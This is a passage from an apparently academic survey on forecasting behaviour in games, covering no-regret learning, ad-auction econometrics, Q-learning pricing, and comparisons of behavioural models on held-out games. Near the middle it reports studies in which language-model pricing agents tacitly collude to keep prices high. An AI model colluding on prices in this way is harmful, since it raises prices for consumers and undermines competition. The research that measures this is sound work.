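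Over the first 38 rounds, though, Row's chance of heads averages 45.5 percent and Column's 49.5 percent. If *q* is Column's chance of heads, Row's score changes by 0.15(2*q* − 1) each round, so the average of 2*q* − 1 over *T* rounds is the total change in Row's score divided by 0.15*T*. Bailey and Piliouras showed that each loop is wider than the last by a constant amount and takes time proportional to its width. The scores therefore grow only in proportion to √*T*, and the average of *q* approaches one half.

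So equilibrium accurately predicts these players' average behaviour over many rounds but is a poor guide to any particular round. After 33 updates, for example, a Column player who knew Row's rule could show heads and expect to win about 0.8 pennies.

Other learning algorithms cycle as gradient descent does. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that a continuous-time version of the whole family keeps returning close to its starting point. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) suggests that, under some technical conditions, any algorithm with the best possible no-regret guarantee will oscillate in this way. Some modified algorithms do converge. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) compares two "optimistic" variants, which use recent payoffs to anticipate the next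 ones. Optimistic gradient descent approaches equilibrium at a known rate, but the best earlier guarantee for the optimistic logit algorithm could be arbitrarily slow, depending on the game. An observer who wants to forecast a single round therefore needs to know which algorithm the players use.

The same reasoning implies that gradient learners would show no own-payoff effect in their long-run averages in the 320-cent game. Row's score for Top now changes in proportion to 320*q* − 40, where *q* is the probability that Column plays Left, so the average of *q* must approach one in eight. Column's score changes in proportion to 80*p* − 40, where *p* is the probability that Row plays Top, so the average of *p* must approach one half. The people in Jack Ochs's experiments still showed the effect after as many as 50 rounds, so either that was too few rounds or they were learning in some other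 way.

Low regret implies much less in games without zero-sum structure. Average play then approaches a set of outcomes called coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action. This set can be very large, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that it can include outcomes where players use only actions that are always worse than some alternative. Even in zero-sum games, the result for average strategies can fail if the payoffs change periodically, according to *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021).

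### Recovering what bidders want

Low regret is still a useful assumption for inferring payoffs from behaviour. A search company can see what advertisers bid for a click but not what a click is worth to them, and it needs those values to judge a new auction design. Economists usually infer them by assuming that the bids are in equilibrium. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assume only that advertisers have low regret.

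Suppose an advertiser's changing bids bought 100 clicks for $100 in a week. From the other bids, the analyst works out that a steady higher bid would have bought 120 clicks for $140, and a steady lower bid 80 clicks for $70. If the advertiser has no regret about the higher bid, the 20 extra clicks were worth at most $40, so a click is worth at most $2. If it has no regret about the lower bid, the 20 clicks it would have lost were worth at least $30, so a click is worth at least $1.50. Allowing $10 of regret widens the range to $1 to $2.50.

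In general, let Δ*P*(*b*) be the change in average clicks from switching to a fixed bid *b*, and Δ*C*(*b*) the change in average cost. A value *v* is consistent with regret of at most ε if

*v*Δ*P*(*b*) ≤ Δ*C*(*b*) + ε for every *b*.

The method returns every pair of *v* and ε that satisfies this condition. When Nekipelov and colleagues need a single estimate, they choose the value with the smallest regret relative to the payoff from the best fixed bid.

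Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's Bing, all in the same industry and all changing their bids often enough to suggest that software was setting them. The average bid was about 60 percent of the estimated value. In a typical account, about 30 percent of the listings had almost no regret. Regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 percent, which they interpret as a sign that the bidding was still in a learning phase. This is plausible but hard to check, because a large regret could also mean that the advertiser's value changed during the week or that it wanted something other than profit from clicks.

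Bing's data do not include bidders' true values, so Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on auctions where they assigned the values themselves. Their 120 participants bid in groups of five, with one auction per second for 25 minutes, and never settled into an equilibrium. In the format that search engines commonly use, the regret method's estimates had an error of 25.5 percent, compared with 28.9 and 30.6 percent for two methods based on equilibrium. Only the difference between 25.5 and 30.6 percent was statistically significant. In a format where bidding one's true value is always best, the regret method and the equilibrium method both had an error of 23.4 percent.

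The assumption of low regret did not hold equally well for all players. In the second half of the session, players with the highest assigned value lost less than 6 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. The low-value players kept trying to win positions that were not worth the price, and every method estimated their values badly. Nisan and Noti assigned values at random, so the difference cannot come from the kind of people in each group.

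Forecasting a bidder's next bid requires a specific learning rule as well as the bidder's value for the item. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) estimated both for thousands of Bing bidders and compared the forecasts with those of machine-learning methods that extrapolate from past bids.

| Average forecast error | Similar conditions | Trained on nights, tested on days with higher bids |
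|---|---|---|
| Gradient learner | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to the last period | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Machine learning on past bids | 10.4–11.7% | 19.1–22.6% |

The two columns cover forecasts of different lengths, so results can be compared only within a column. Modelling the bidder as a learner gave much better forecasts than assuming an immediate best response, and better forecasts than extrapolation when bids shifted. But the learning model also used data on the clicks and costs available at each possible bid during the day, which the extrapolation methods did not have. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave a neural network the same data, it forecast nearly as well as the gradient learner. Much of the learning model's advantage therefore came from the payoff data rather than from the theory of learning. The test also covered only a change in market conditions, not a change in the auction's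 rules.

### Replicator dynamics and where they fail

Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates how good each action is and updates the estimates from experience. In a version without memory of earlier rounds, an agent that receives reward *r* from an action changes its estimate *Q* for that action to (1 − α)*Q* + α*r*, where α sets the speed of learning. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*), where a higher temperature *T* means more exploration.

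Following many such agents step by step is laborious, so theorists replace the steps with a smooth flow. If *x*ᵢ is the probability of action *i* and *r*ᵢ its expected reward, *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) gives the growth rate of *x*ᵢ as

*r*ᵢ − Σ *x*ⱼ*r*ⱼ − *T*(ln *x*ᵢ − Σ *x*ⱼ ln *x*ⱼ).

The first two terms are the replicator dynamics, which biologists use to model populations whose members reproduce according to their success. They make an action more likely if it earns more than the average. The last term represents exploration and pulls the probabilities back towards equality.

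The flow stops when *r*ᵢ − *T* ln *x*ᵢ is the same for every action in use. Then *x*ᵢ is proportional to e^(*r*ᵢ/*T*), which is the logit formula with λ = 1/*T*, so the resting points of this learning are quantal response equilibria. Two Q-learners with a temperature of 20 cents that settled in the 320-cent game would choose Top 82 percent of the time and Left 22 percent, the QRE for λ = 0.05. Here the programmer sets λ, so it doesn't have to be estimated from choices. Gradient learners choose Top 50 percent of the time on average, although they learn from the same payoffs.

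The approximation can fail for several reasons, one being that real agents learn in steps. In continuous time, the strategies of the matching-pennies players who started with 60 and 50 percent chances of heads would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, and Row's chance of heads would stay between 40 and 60 percent. With steps of 0.15, it fell to 9 percent after 33 updates.

The flow also uses the expected reward of every action, as the update rule in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) shows. An ordinary Q-learner sees only the reward of the action it took, given what the other agents did that time, so it may hardly ever revise a bad estimate of an action it rarely tries. Agents that remember past moves, or that explore less over time, depart further from the flow. *Learning in Multiagent Systems* therefore warns against applying results about replicator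 dynamics directly to learning agents.

### Pricing algorithms as a test

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known experiment on Q-learners in a market. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes and replicates it. Two firms with a unit cost of 1 repeatedly choose among 15 prices. If the firms played once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.93. Each firm's agent remembers both firms' last prices, which gives 225 possible states, and estimates the long-run profit of each price in each state. It mostly charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, less often as training goes on.

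Nobody tells the agents to cooperate, and they cannot communicate except through their prices. In the replication, 1,024 pairs still ended up at an average price of about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The single-round equilibrium predicts this price badly, and the theory of repeated games allows so many outcomes that it hardly gives a prediction.

Calvano and his co-authors also forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices rose back to their earlier level. The researchers interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, like the strategies that sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

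Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern but rejected the interpretation. They switched off learning and examined the finished policies, the tables that set each agent's price in every state. When they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Xavier Lambin and a co-author had already found this in the same environment. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the agents would have returned to it after any disturbance.

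Undercutting for a single period lost money in 92 percent of pairs, as in the original experiment. But an agent that could plan its best sequence of prices against its partner's fixed policy would have earned 17.5 percent more on average. The agents kept prices high because they had stopped exploring before they found these better plans. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the gain from planning was still 10.4 percent.

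The strongest evidence against a general punishment strategy came from pairing agents that had trained separately. An agent that had learned to punish undercutting should be able to do so with a new partner, but prices fell to 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and his co-authors had also found a collapse when they changed the partners, but their agents kept learning and partly recovered over tens of thousands of further periods.

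The high prices may also not generalise to other settings. With 200 possible prices instead of 15, the pairs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment reached only 23 percent of the way to monopoly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which enough random exploration eliminated collusion among Q-learners. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), algorithms that update only their estimate for the price they charged can stay close to monopoly, while those that also work out what other prices would have earned end up competing. These missed payoffs also matter in models of human learning. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

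These objections count against Q-learning as a model of real pricing, but they don't show that other algorithms would price competitively. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a result in which prices come close to monopoly levels, without any threats, when one firm uses any no-regret algorithm and the other maximises its own revenue. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices when firms repeatedly estimate demand with a flawed model and charge the price that looks best. Studies of German petrol stations found that margins rose after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but only where a station had competitors. One estimate put the rise at 9 to 28 percent. The data don't show how the algorithms learned.

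Language models are a harder case for this approach. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which language-model agents, given a brief instruction to maximise profit, reached high prices within a few dozen periods. They did not learn to do this by trial and error in the market, as Q-learners do. Nobody can derive a price from the way a language model was trained, so researchers have to measure what each model does. *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds that the tendency to collude differs widely between models of similar capability, and that mixing different models in one market does not in itself reduce collusion.

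Unlike a Q-learner's prices, a language-model agent's prices also depend on its written instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents told to be patient raised prices by 57 percent when they ran on GPT-5-mini and by 22 percent on DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers told patient agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices fell by 29 percent instead of rising.

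### Frozen policies and agents still learning

An agent that is still learning will adapt to new incentives, though perhaps slowly and not in the way a designer hopes. A frozen policy, whose training has stopped, keeps choosing as before until somebody retrains or replaces it.

Suppose two programs learn the 320-cent game and Row's program ends up choosing Top 82 percent of the time. The prize then falls to 44 cents. If the program is still learning, its estimate for Top falls and it starts to choose Bottom more often. If its policy is frozen and does not take the payoffs as an input, it keeps choosing Top 82 percent of the time. A frozen policy that does take them as an input may change its choice at once, but its training determines how.

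The same difference matters to a regulator who fines firms for high prices. The fine changes what a learning algorithm does only if the firm subtracts it from the profit the algorithm learns from. It doesn't change a frozen policy, so any response has to come from the people who decide whether to retrain that policy. To forecast the fine's effect, the regulator then needs to model the firm as well as the software.

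Freezing an agent's learning makes other forecasts easier. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could list every state of their frozen pricing agents and calculate the exact best response without a theory of how the agents reason. If the agents were still learning, that response might stop working as soon as they adjusted. Many deployed systems fall between these cases, because developers retrain them from time to time or because their parameters are fixed but they can respond to earlier events in an interaction.

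### Estimating the game between trained policies

Listing every state is impossible in most realistic games. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey, uses a simulator instead of a written list of payoffs. The analyst collects or trains a set of policies, simulates each combination many times, and records the average payoffs in a table. The analyst can then treat the policies as actions in an ordinary game and solve it for equilibria. Researchers have applied this method to auctions, markets, recreational games and cybersecurity.

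Suppose two firms can each deploy pricing policy A or B, and the simulations give these average profits:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100, 100 | 60, 102 |
| **B** | 102, 60 | 80, 80 |

B is the better choice against either policy, so the only equilibrium is for both firms to deploy B and earn 80. But if each average has a standard error of 2, the difference between 102 and 100 could easily be noise. If B really earns 99 against A, then both firms deploying A is also an equilibrium, in which each earns 100. The analyst would need 16 times as many simulations to reduce the standard errors to 0.5.

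Running more simulations cannot reveal a policy that is missing from the table. For example, a table of the policies learned by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners could easily leave out the plans that earn 17.5 percent more. A common remedy is to train a new policy against the current equilibrium, add it to the table if it earns more, and solve the game again.

The method combines all three approaches. Learning produces the policies, simulation measures their payoffs, and the equilibrium assumes that the firms choose among those policies rationally, as Alice and Bob did when they submitted their programs. If the firms instead buy whatever software their supplier recommends, the table still predicts what each pair of policies will earn, but the equilibrium may be wrong about which pair they deploy.

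## Which models predict behaviour in games they were not fitted to

With suitable parameters, QRE, the cognitive hierarchy and quantal level-k all predict that most people will choose Top in the 320-cent game. A regulator planning a new auction needs to know which of these models will also predict behaviour in a game that nobody has played. New games are also a fair test of the two traditions. If fitted models merely summarise old data, they should fail on new games, and a model derived from rationality should predict better because it never depended on that data.

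### Why a good fit proves little

Adding a parameter to a model can never worsen its best fit to the data used for fitting, because the researcher can always set the new parameter so that it changes nothing. Some of any improvement may come from overfitting, which means matching accidents in the data, such as the one student in 25 who chose Bottom.

To test whether a model predicts behaviour in new games, researchers can fit its parameters on one set of games, fix them, and score the model on the rest. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this in the final, 2017 version of their comparison of behavioural models. They divided the games into ten parts and tested each model on every part in turn, after fitting it on the other nine. They did this for ten different random divisions. An earlier version divided individual choices instead, so choices from the same game could appear in both the fitting data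 and the test data. Dividing by game is stricter because the model is fitted without any data from the games it has to predict.

A model's rank on the games it was fitted to matched its rank on the held-out games only 45 percent of the time. One variant with eight parameters came fifth on the fitted games and fourteenth on the held-out games.

### Five behavioural models on 142 games

Wright and Leyton-Brown combined ten published data sets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They compared level-k, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, QRE, quantal level-k, noisy introspection and a version of Nash equilibrium with an adjustable probability of error. In noisy introspection, players reason about beliefs about beliefs without a fixed limit, but each deeper step is less precise.

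Quantal level-k, which combines steps of reasoning with errors that are less likely the more payoff they lose, predicted best overall. In most of the individual data sets, no other model was significantly better. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy performed about equally well, so it seems to matter little whether players respond to one lower level or to a mixture of them. QRE and noisy introspection predicted better than those two models in five data sets and worse in five others, including the combined data. Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that limited steps of reasoning and payoff-sensitive errors are separate features of human play, and that a good model needs both.

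Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model in all but two of the data sets. Quantal level-k was significantly better on the combined data and on six of the ten separate sets, even when compared with whichever equilibrium best fitted the test data. When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the equilibrium model's error probability, uniform random choice made up well over half of the model's prediction.

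Wright and Leyton-Brown then tested variants of quantal level-k and found the original needlessly complicated. In its best fit, level-2 players believed that level-1 players were much less precise than they were. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the model was approximating a cognitive hierarchy, since expecting one very noisy opponent is much like expecting a mixture of careful and random ones. The Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy, which includes this mixture, predicted better with two parameters than quantal level-k did with five.

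| Model | Fitted parameters | Likelihood of held-out choices, relative to random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 10¹⁰⁸·⁷ |
| Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 10¹¹⁰·⁵ |
| Best variant, with levels 0 to 3 | 7 | 10¹¹³·⁵ |

These ratios are enormous because they multiply the probabilities of many choices. A tenth of the data is about 1,400 choices, so a ratio of 10⁹⁰ means that the model gave the typical choice a probability about 16 percent higher than random guessing would. For the other three models, it was 20 or 21 percent higher. In a game with three actions, a 20 percent increase raises the probability of a typical observed choice from 33 to about 40 percent. The models differ reliably, but the best ones perform almost equally well.

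Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter model and suggest starting with τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20 for each cent of payoff. With those values, it predicts 84 percent Top and 35 percent Left in the 320-cent game, where Goeree and Holt observed 96 and 16. It gets the direction of both effects right, but its predictions are closer to 50 percent than the students' choices were, mainly because it assumes a third of players choose at random. A researcher with data on similar students would do better to refit the model.

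### Measuring how much of behaviour a model captures

A likelihood ratio can rank models, but it doesn't show how much they could improve. In symmetric matching pennies, where people split about evenly between the two actions, no model could predict an individual's choice correctly more than about half the time. A 50 percent error rate would therefore be about the best possible in that game, though it would be poor in a game where everybody chooses the same action.

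Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a measure called completeness that takes this into account. They published it in 2022, after a preprint entitled *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). If *e* is a prediction's expected error, the completeness of a model is

κ = [*e*(naive guess) − *e*(model)] / [*e*(naive guess) − *e*(best possible prediction)].

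The model's error is the lowest it can reach with any parameter values. A model scores 0 percent if it predicts no better than the naive guess, and 100 percent if it predicts as well as possible from the same information.

Suppose random guessing is wrong in 67 percent of games, a model is wrong in 28 percent, and the best possible prediction is never wrong. The model's completeness is (67 − 28)/67, or 58 percent. If the best possible prediction were wrong in 10 percent of games, the model's completeness would be (67 − 28)/(67 − 10), or 68 percent.

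Completeness therefore depends on the benchmark, so scores from studies with different benchmarks are not comparable. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* also warns that the score changes with the data set and with the features of the game that the predictions may use.

A model can also score high on completeness simply because it is flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits behaviour made up by researchers. A good theory should score high on both. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points to an apparent trade-off between the two, with machine-learning algorithms generally scoring high on completeness. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) changes completeness itself, lowering a theory's score if its parameters allow many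 poor fits.

### Games chosen by a machine

In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) used machine learning to look for patterns that existing theories had missed. They predicted only the most common action in each game, and every game gave each player three actions. They began with 86 laboratory games that Wright and Leyton-Brown had also used.

One of the simplest rules assumes that everyone is a level-1 player, who picks the action with the highest average payoff. It correctly predicted the most common action in 72 percent of the games, for a completeness of 58 percent. Picking at random among the actions that belong to a pure-strategy equilibrium was right in 42 percent of the games, and blind guessing would be right in 33 percent. The level-1 rule would fail Wright and Leyton-Brown's own test for strategic behaviour, because a level-1 player ignores the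 opponent's payoffs.

Fudenberg and Liang then trained a decision tree, an algorithm that predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about each action, such as whether it belongs to an equilibrium. The tree was right in 77 percent of the games. They looked closely at nine games that it had predicted correctly and the level-1 rule had not. In one of them, Row's possible payoffs were:

| Row's action | Possible payoffs | Average | Share who chose it |
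|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45, 50, 21 | 38.7 | 81% |
| Second | 41, 0, 40 | 27.0 | 6% |
| Third | 40, 100, 0 | 46.7 | 13% |

The third action has the highest average payoff, but it might pay nothing. Most people preferred the safer first action, and in the other eight games they also favoured an action with a slightly lower average and less variation. This looks like risk aversion, so Fudenberg and Liang raised each payoff to a power α before averaging. With α estimated at 0.625, the first action in this game averages 9.7 and the third 9.3, so the rule correctly predicts the first. Over all 86 games it was right 79 percent of the time, slightly more often than the tree that inspired it.

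Next they tested whether the result depended on which games experimenters had chosen to study. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play 200 games with random payoffs. The level-1 rule predicted play in these games even better. To find out where it failed, they trained an algorithm to predict how often people would follow the risk-averse version of the rule. They then generated random games, keeping only those in which the algorithm predicted that at most half of the players would follow that version, until they had another 200. Forty people played each one.

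| Correct predictions of the most common action | 86 laboratory games | 200 random games | 200 machine-chosen games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Pure-strategy equilibrium, picked at random | 42% | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Level-1 | 72% | 87% | 36% | 64% |
| Level-1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 38% | 68% |
| Decision tree | 77% | 86% | 67% | 70% |

The risk-averse rule's accuracy fell from 92 percent in the random games to 38 percent in the machine-chosen ones. Where the players were recruited doesn't explain much of the variation in accuracy between sets of games. When Mechanical Turk workers played the original laboratory games, the level-1 rule was right 68 percent of the time, close to the 72 percent for laboratory subjects.

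When researchers randomly divide one collection of games into a fitting set and a test set, the test games resemble the fitted ones, so a model can predict them well and still be wrong about other kinds of games. A new auction format may resemble the machine-chosen games more than the random ones.

The best tree for the machine-chosen games was too complicated to interpret, so Fudenberg and Liang looked at one with only two questions, both about whether an action belonged to a Pareto-dominant equilibrium, one that is better for both players than any other equilibrium. In one typical game, each player gets 90 if both choose their first action, and that outcome is an equilibrium. The risk-averse level-1 rule predicts the second action instead, because it is safer against a random opponent. Predicting the Pareto-dominant equilibrium was right in 65 percent of the machine-chosen games, almost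 as often as the complicated tree.

The best simple account of the games in which level-1 failed was thus a rule based partly on equilibrium. The rule also used a regularity found in data to select among several equilibria, which the publicity argument could not do. But it was only slightly better than guessing in the laboratory games and was right in 56 percent of all 486 games, compared with 68 percent for the risk-averse level-1 rule.

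The two rules tended to fail in different games. Both were right in 155 games, only the equilibrium rule in 115, only the level-1 rule in 175, and neither in 41. Someone who always knew which rule to use would be right in 92 percent of the games. Each rule can be stated in one sentence, and Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to choose between them from features of the game. This hybrid predicted better than either rule alone.

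### Neural networks as predictors

A neural network can learn a forecasting rule without anyone specifying its form. In 2016, Jason Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced GameNet, a network that learns level-0 behaviour from data. It gave the same forecast for an action wherever that action appeared in the payoff table, and it could handle games of different sizes. It was far more accurate than a quantal cognitive hierarchy whose level-0 players choose at random, which showed that the older models had not captured everything predictable about human play.

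Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected enough data to measure the gap. They generated 1,208 games with two actions for each player and counted each game twice, once from each player's side. In the United States, 4,673 people made 93,460 choices. Each played 20 games against changing opponents for a bonus of up to 50 cents and learned no results until the end.

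Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network on these choices and used its accuracy as the benchmark for completeness. Nash equilibrium scored 22 percent. A level-1 model with noisy choice and risk aversion scored 82 percent with the same parameters in every game. This strongly supports the older behavioural models, which researchers had developed on far fewer games. The benchmark is only the best network they trained, so a score of 100 percent would not mean perfect prediction. They left out every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, so their results don't cover matching pennies.

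To explain the remaining 18 points, the researchers kept the behavioural model but let a small neural network set its parameters separately for each game. A level-2 model scored 96 percent when the network set how noisy players were and how noisy they expected others to be. Letting the number of reasoning steps vary as well raised the score only to 97 percent. The older models therefore fell short mostly because they did not account for people choosing more precisely in some games than in others.

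Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of games that made people less precise, such as the number of steps needed to reach the equilibrium and the difficulty of the trade-offs between actions. They combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about a thousand new players. As expected, people took longer over games with a high index and were less sure that they had chosen well, although both correlations were below 0.25. Players also responded less sharply to differences in expected payoff in those games. A designer could use this finding directly, because two sets of rules with the same equilibrium may produce different amounts of error.

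### ElementaryNet and the evidence for strategic reasoning

To prove that GameNet's level-0 part can reason about opponents, d'Eon and colleagues showed how to set its parameters so that it carries out these steps:

1. find the largest payoff that the opponent could get from each of their actions
2. mark the opponent's action with the largest of these payoffs
3. keep the player's own payoffs against that action and set the rest to zero
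4. make a noisy choice of the best one.

The first two steps form a belief about the opponent, and the last two respond to it. A network that can do this does not need a separate level 1.

ElementaryNet rules this out by first reducing the two payoffs at each outcome to one number. If that number is the sum, the network cannot distinguish an outcome that gives Row 320 and Column 40 from one that gives Row 40 and Column 320. It might favour actions with high combined payoffs, but it cannot infer Column's preferences and then use them to select the best action for Row.

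D'Eon and colleagues collected 26,553 choices in 366 games from twelve experiments, including the ten that Wright and Leyton-Brown had used. They fitted each network on 60 percent of the games, used another 20 percent to choose its settings, and tested it on the last 20 percent. Because the results depended heavily on which games were in the test set, they repeated this for 50 random splits and compared the models on the same splits.

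ElementaryNet combined with a quantal cognitive hierarchy predicted as well as GameNet, with no statistically significant difference between them. Without the hierarchy, it predicted worse than even the simple baseline of a quantal cognitive hierarchy with random level-0 players. So people in these experiments respond to what they expect others to do.

The exact form of the reasoning made much less difference. Accuracy was similar with one, two or three levels, or a Poisson distribution over levels. The test therefore rules out purely non-strategic accounts, but it is weaker evidence that people literally reason in steps, because players in a noisy equilibrium model also respond to expectations about each other, and d'Eon and colleagues did not test such a model on top of ElementaryNet.

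In each version with a hierarchy, more than 70 percent of the fitted weight fell on level-0 players, compared with 33 percent in the baseline. The baseline's level-0 players pick at random, so anyone with a sensible habit has to be counted as a strategic player who makes mistakes. In ElementaryNet, level 0 can include players with such habits, for example those who look for the outcome with the largest total payoff, so the higher figure doesn't mean that 70 percent of people choose thoughtlessly.

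These habits depend partly on the other player's payoffs. When d'Eon and colleagues restricted level 0 to a player's own payoffs, accuracy fell most of the way back to the baseline. Giving it four fixed inputs (own payoffs, the opponent's payoffs, their sum and their difference) improved accuracy a great deal, but not as much as a single combination learned from data. An earlier preprint by d'Eon and colleagues reported no loss from fixed inputs, so this last result may depend on how researchers set up and train the networks.

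In all of this work, theory provided models that were nearly as accurate as the neural networks and whose forecasts could be explained, but it did not make the networks more accurate. ElementaryNet only equalled GameNet, and the most flexible of Zhu and colleagues' structured models was slightly less accurate than their unrestricted network. A designer can use a structured model to predict what will happen if one prize goes up, and can see which assumption to doubt if the answer looks wrong. The data showed which theoretical ideas to keep. Noisy best response and a few steps of reasoning held up in every test, while the assumption that beliefs match behaviour exactly, at least without noise, did not help to predict how people play a game for the first time.

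### Where equilibrium predicts well

Equilibrium predicts behaviour better in games where it agrees with simpler rules. It was right more often in Fudenberg and Liang's random games than in the laboratory ones, partly because more of the random games could be solved by deleting bad actions. If a player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does, level-1 reasoning and equilibrium both recommend it, so correct predictions in such games are weak evidence that people reason their way to an equilibrium.

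The kind of player may matter too. In one of the two data sets where equilibrium beat some of the behavioural models, the players were fourth- and fifth-year students of finance and accounting, and Wright and Leyton-Brown thought this unusual group might explain the result. But they also cite an experiment in which professional game theorists, despite their training, departed from equilibrium. They suggest that equilibrium may have a larger role in repeated play, where people have a chance to converge on it, though they cite evidence against convergence as well.

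Professional sport combines long experience, high stakes and a nearly zero-sum contest. A penalty kick in football is close to matching pennies, because the kicker and the goalkeeper usually commit to a side at about the same time. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 kicks, mostly from European leagues. Kickers scored at these rates:

| | Goalkeeper covers the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper covers the stronger side |
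|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kick to the stronger side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

Let *g* be the probability that the goalkeeper covers the weaker side. The kicker is indifferent between the two sides when 58.3*g* + 95.0(1 − *g*) = 92.9*g* + 69.9(1 − *g*), which gives *g* = 42 percent. Goalkeepers covered that side 42.3 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the goalkeeper is indifferent when 38.5 percent of kicks go to the weaker side, and kickers sent 40 percent there. Palacios-Huerta also found no sign that players' choices depended on their earlier ones.

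This is a close match for a model with no behavioural parameters, but it is an easier test than predicting a new game because the scoring rates came from the same kicks. The match shows that the players' choices were consistent with each other, but not whether they would adjust correctly if the scoring rates changed. Totals for many players can also look balanced when individual players' choices are not.

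Results from other sports fit equilibrium less closely. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that leading tennis players won about equally often when they served to either side, as equilibrium requires, but switched sides too often for their choices to be random. In 2009, Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. They concluded that pitchers threw too many fastballs, that football teams passed too rarely, and that both were somewhat predictable from their previous choices. An opponent with a good record of these choices could therefore do better by using it than by assuming equilibrium.

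It is also doubtful that professionals carry the skill into unfamiliar games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish footballers played close to equilibrium in laboratory card games, but Wooders reanalysed the data and disputed this. Levitt, John List and David Reiley found in 2010 that American soccer players and professional poker players deviated from equilibrium in such games. Equilibrium is a reasonable starting point for forecasting penalty kicks, but a model fitted to other people's first attempts at unfamiliar games would probably better predict how the same footballers play a new one.

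## Whether fitted parameters are testable, stable and valid after the rules change

The best models in those comparisons predicted play in games that resembled the ones used to fit them. A regulator who uses their parameters to predict bidding in a new auction takes a bigger risk. A model that can fit any behaviour gives her no forecast. Even a model that rules out some behaviour will predict badly if the bidders in her auction reason differently from the players it was fitted to, or if the auction's rules change how they reason.

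### Whether any behaviour could refute QRE

In a QRE, each player adds a random error with mean zero to the expected payoff of each action and then picks the action with the highest total. The usual logit formula also assumes that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action. Haile and colleagues proved that a researcher who relaxes either assumption can make QRE match any behaviour in any single game, provided players take every action at least occasionally.

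Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show how this works for one person choosing between options worth 1 and 2. Suppose she judges the better option correctly, but her error on the worse one is +2 nine times in ten and −18 one time in ten. Her error averages zero, but nine times in ten the worse option seems to be worth 3, so she chooses it.

An analyst can rig the 320-cent game in the same way. Suppose that 96 percent of Goeree and Holt's Row players had chosen Bottom instead of Top, and Column players had still chosen Left 16 percent of the time. Most people in both roles would then have taken the worse action, since Bottom would have been worth 73.6 cents against 84.8 for Top, and Right 41.6 against 78.4 for Left. These choices still form a QRE under the following errors:

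- Row's error on Bottom is +20 cents with probability 0.96 and −480 cents with probability 0.04.
- Column's error on Right is +40 cents with probability 0.84 and −210 cents with probability 0.16.

With this much freedom, a researcher could have reported a perfect fit whichever action the Row players preferred.

Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit is evidence for QRE only to the extent that the assumptions about errors ruled out other results. They do not conclude that QRE is wrong. The logit formula with one λ for both players usually rules out many outcomes. In the 320-cent game, it allows only those along a single curve. But in a three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, it could reproduce almost any split between two of the actions, as long as a particular one of them was at least as common as the other, so a close fit in that game was weak evidence.

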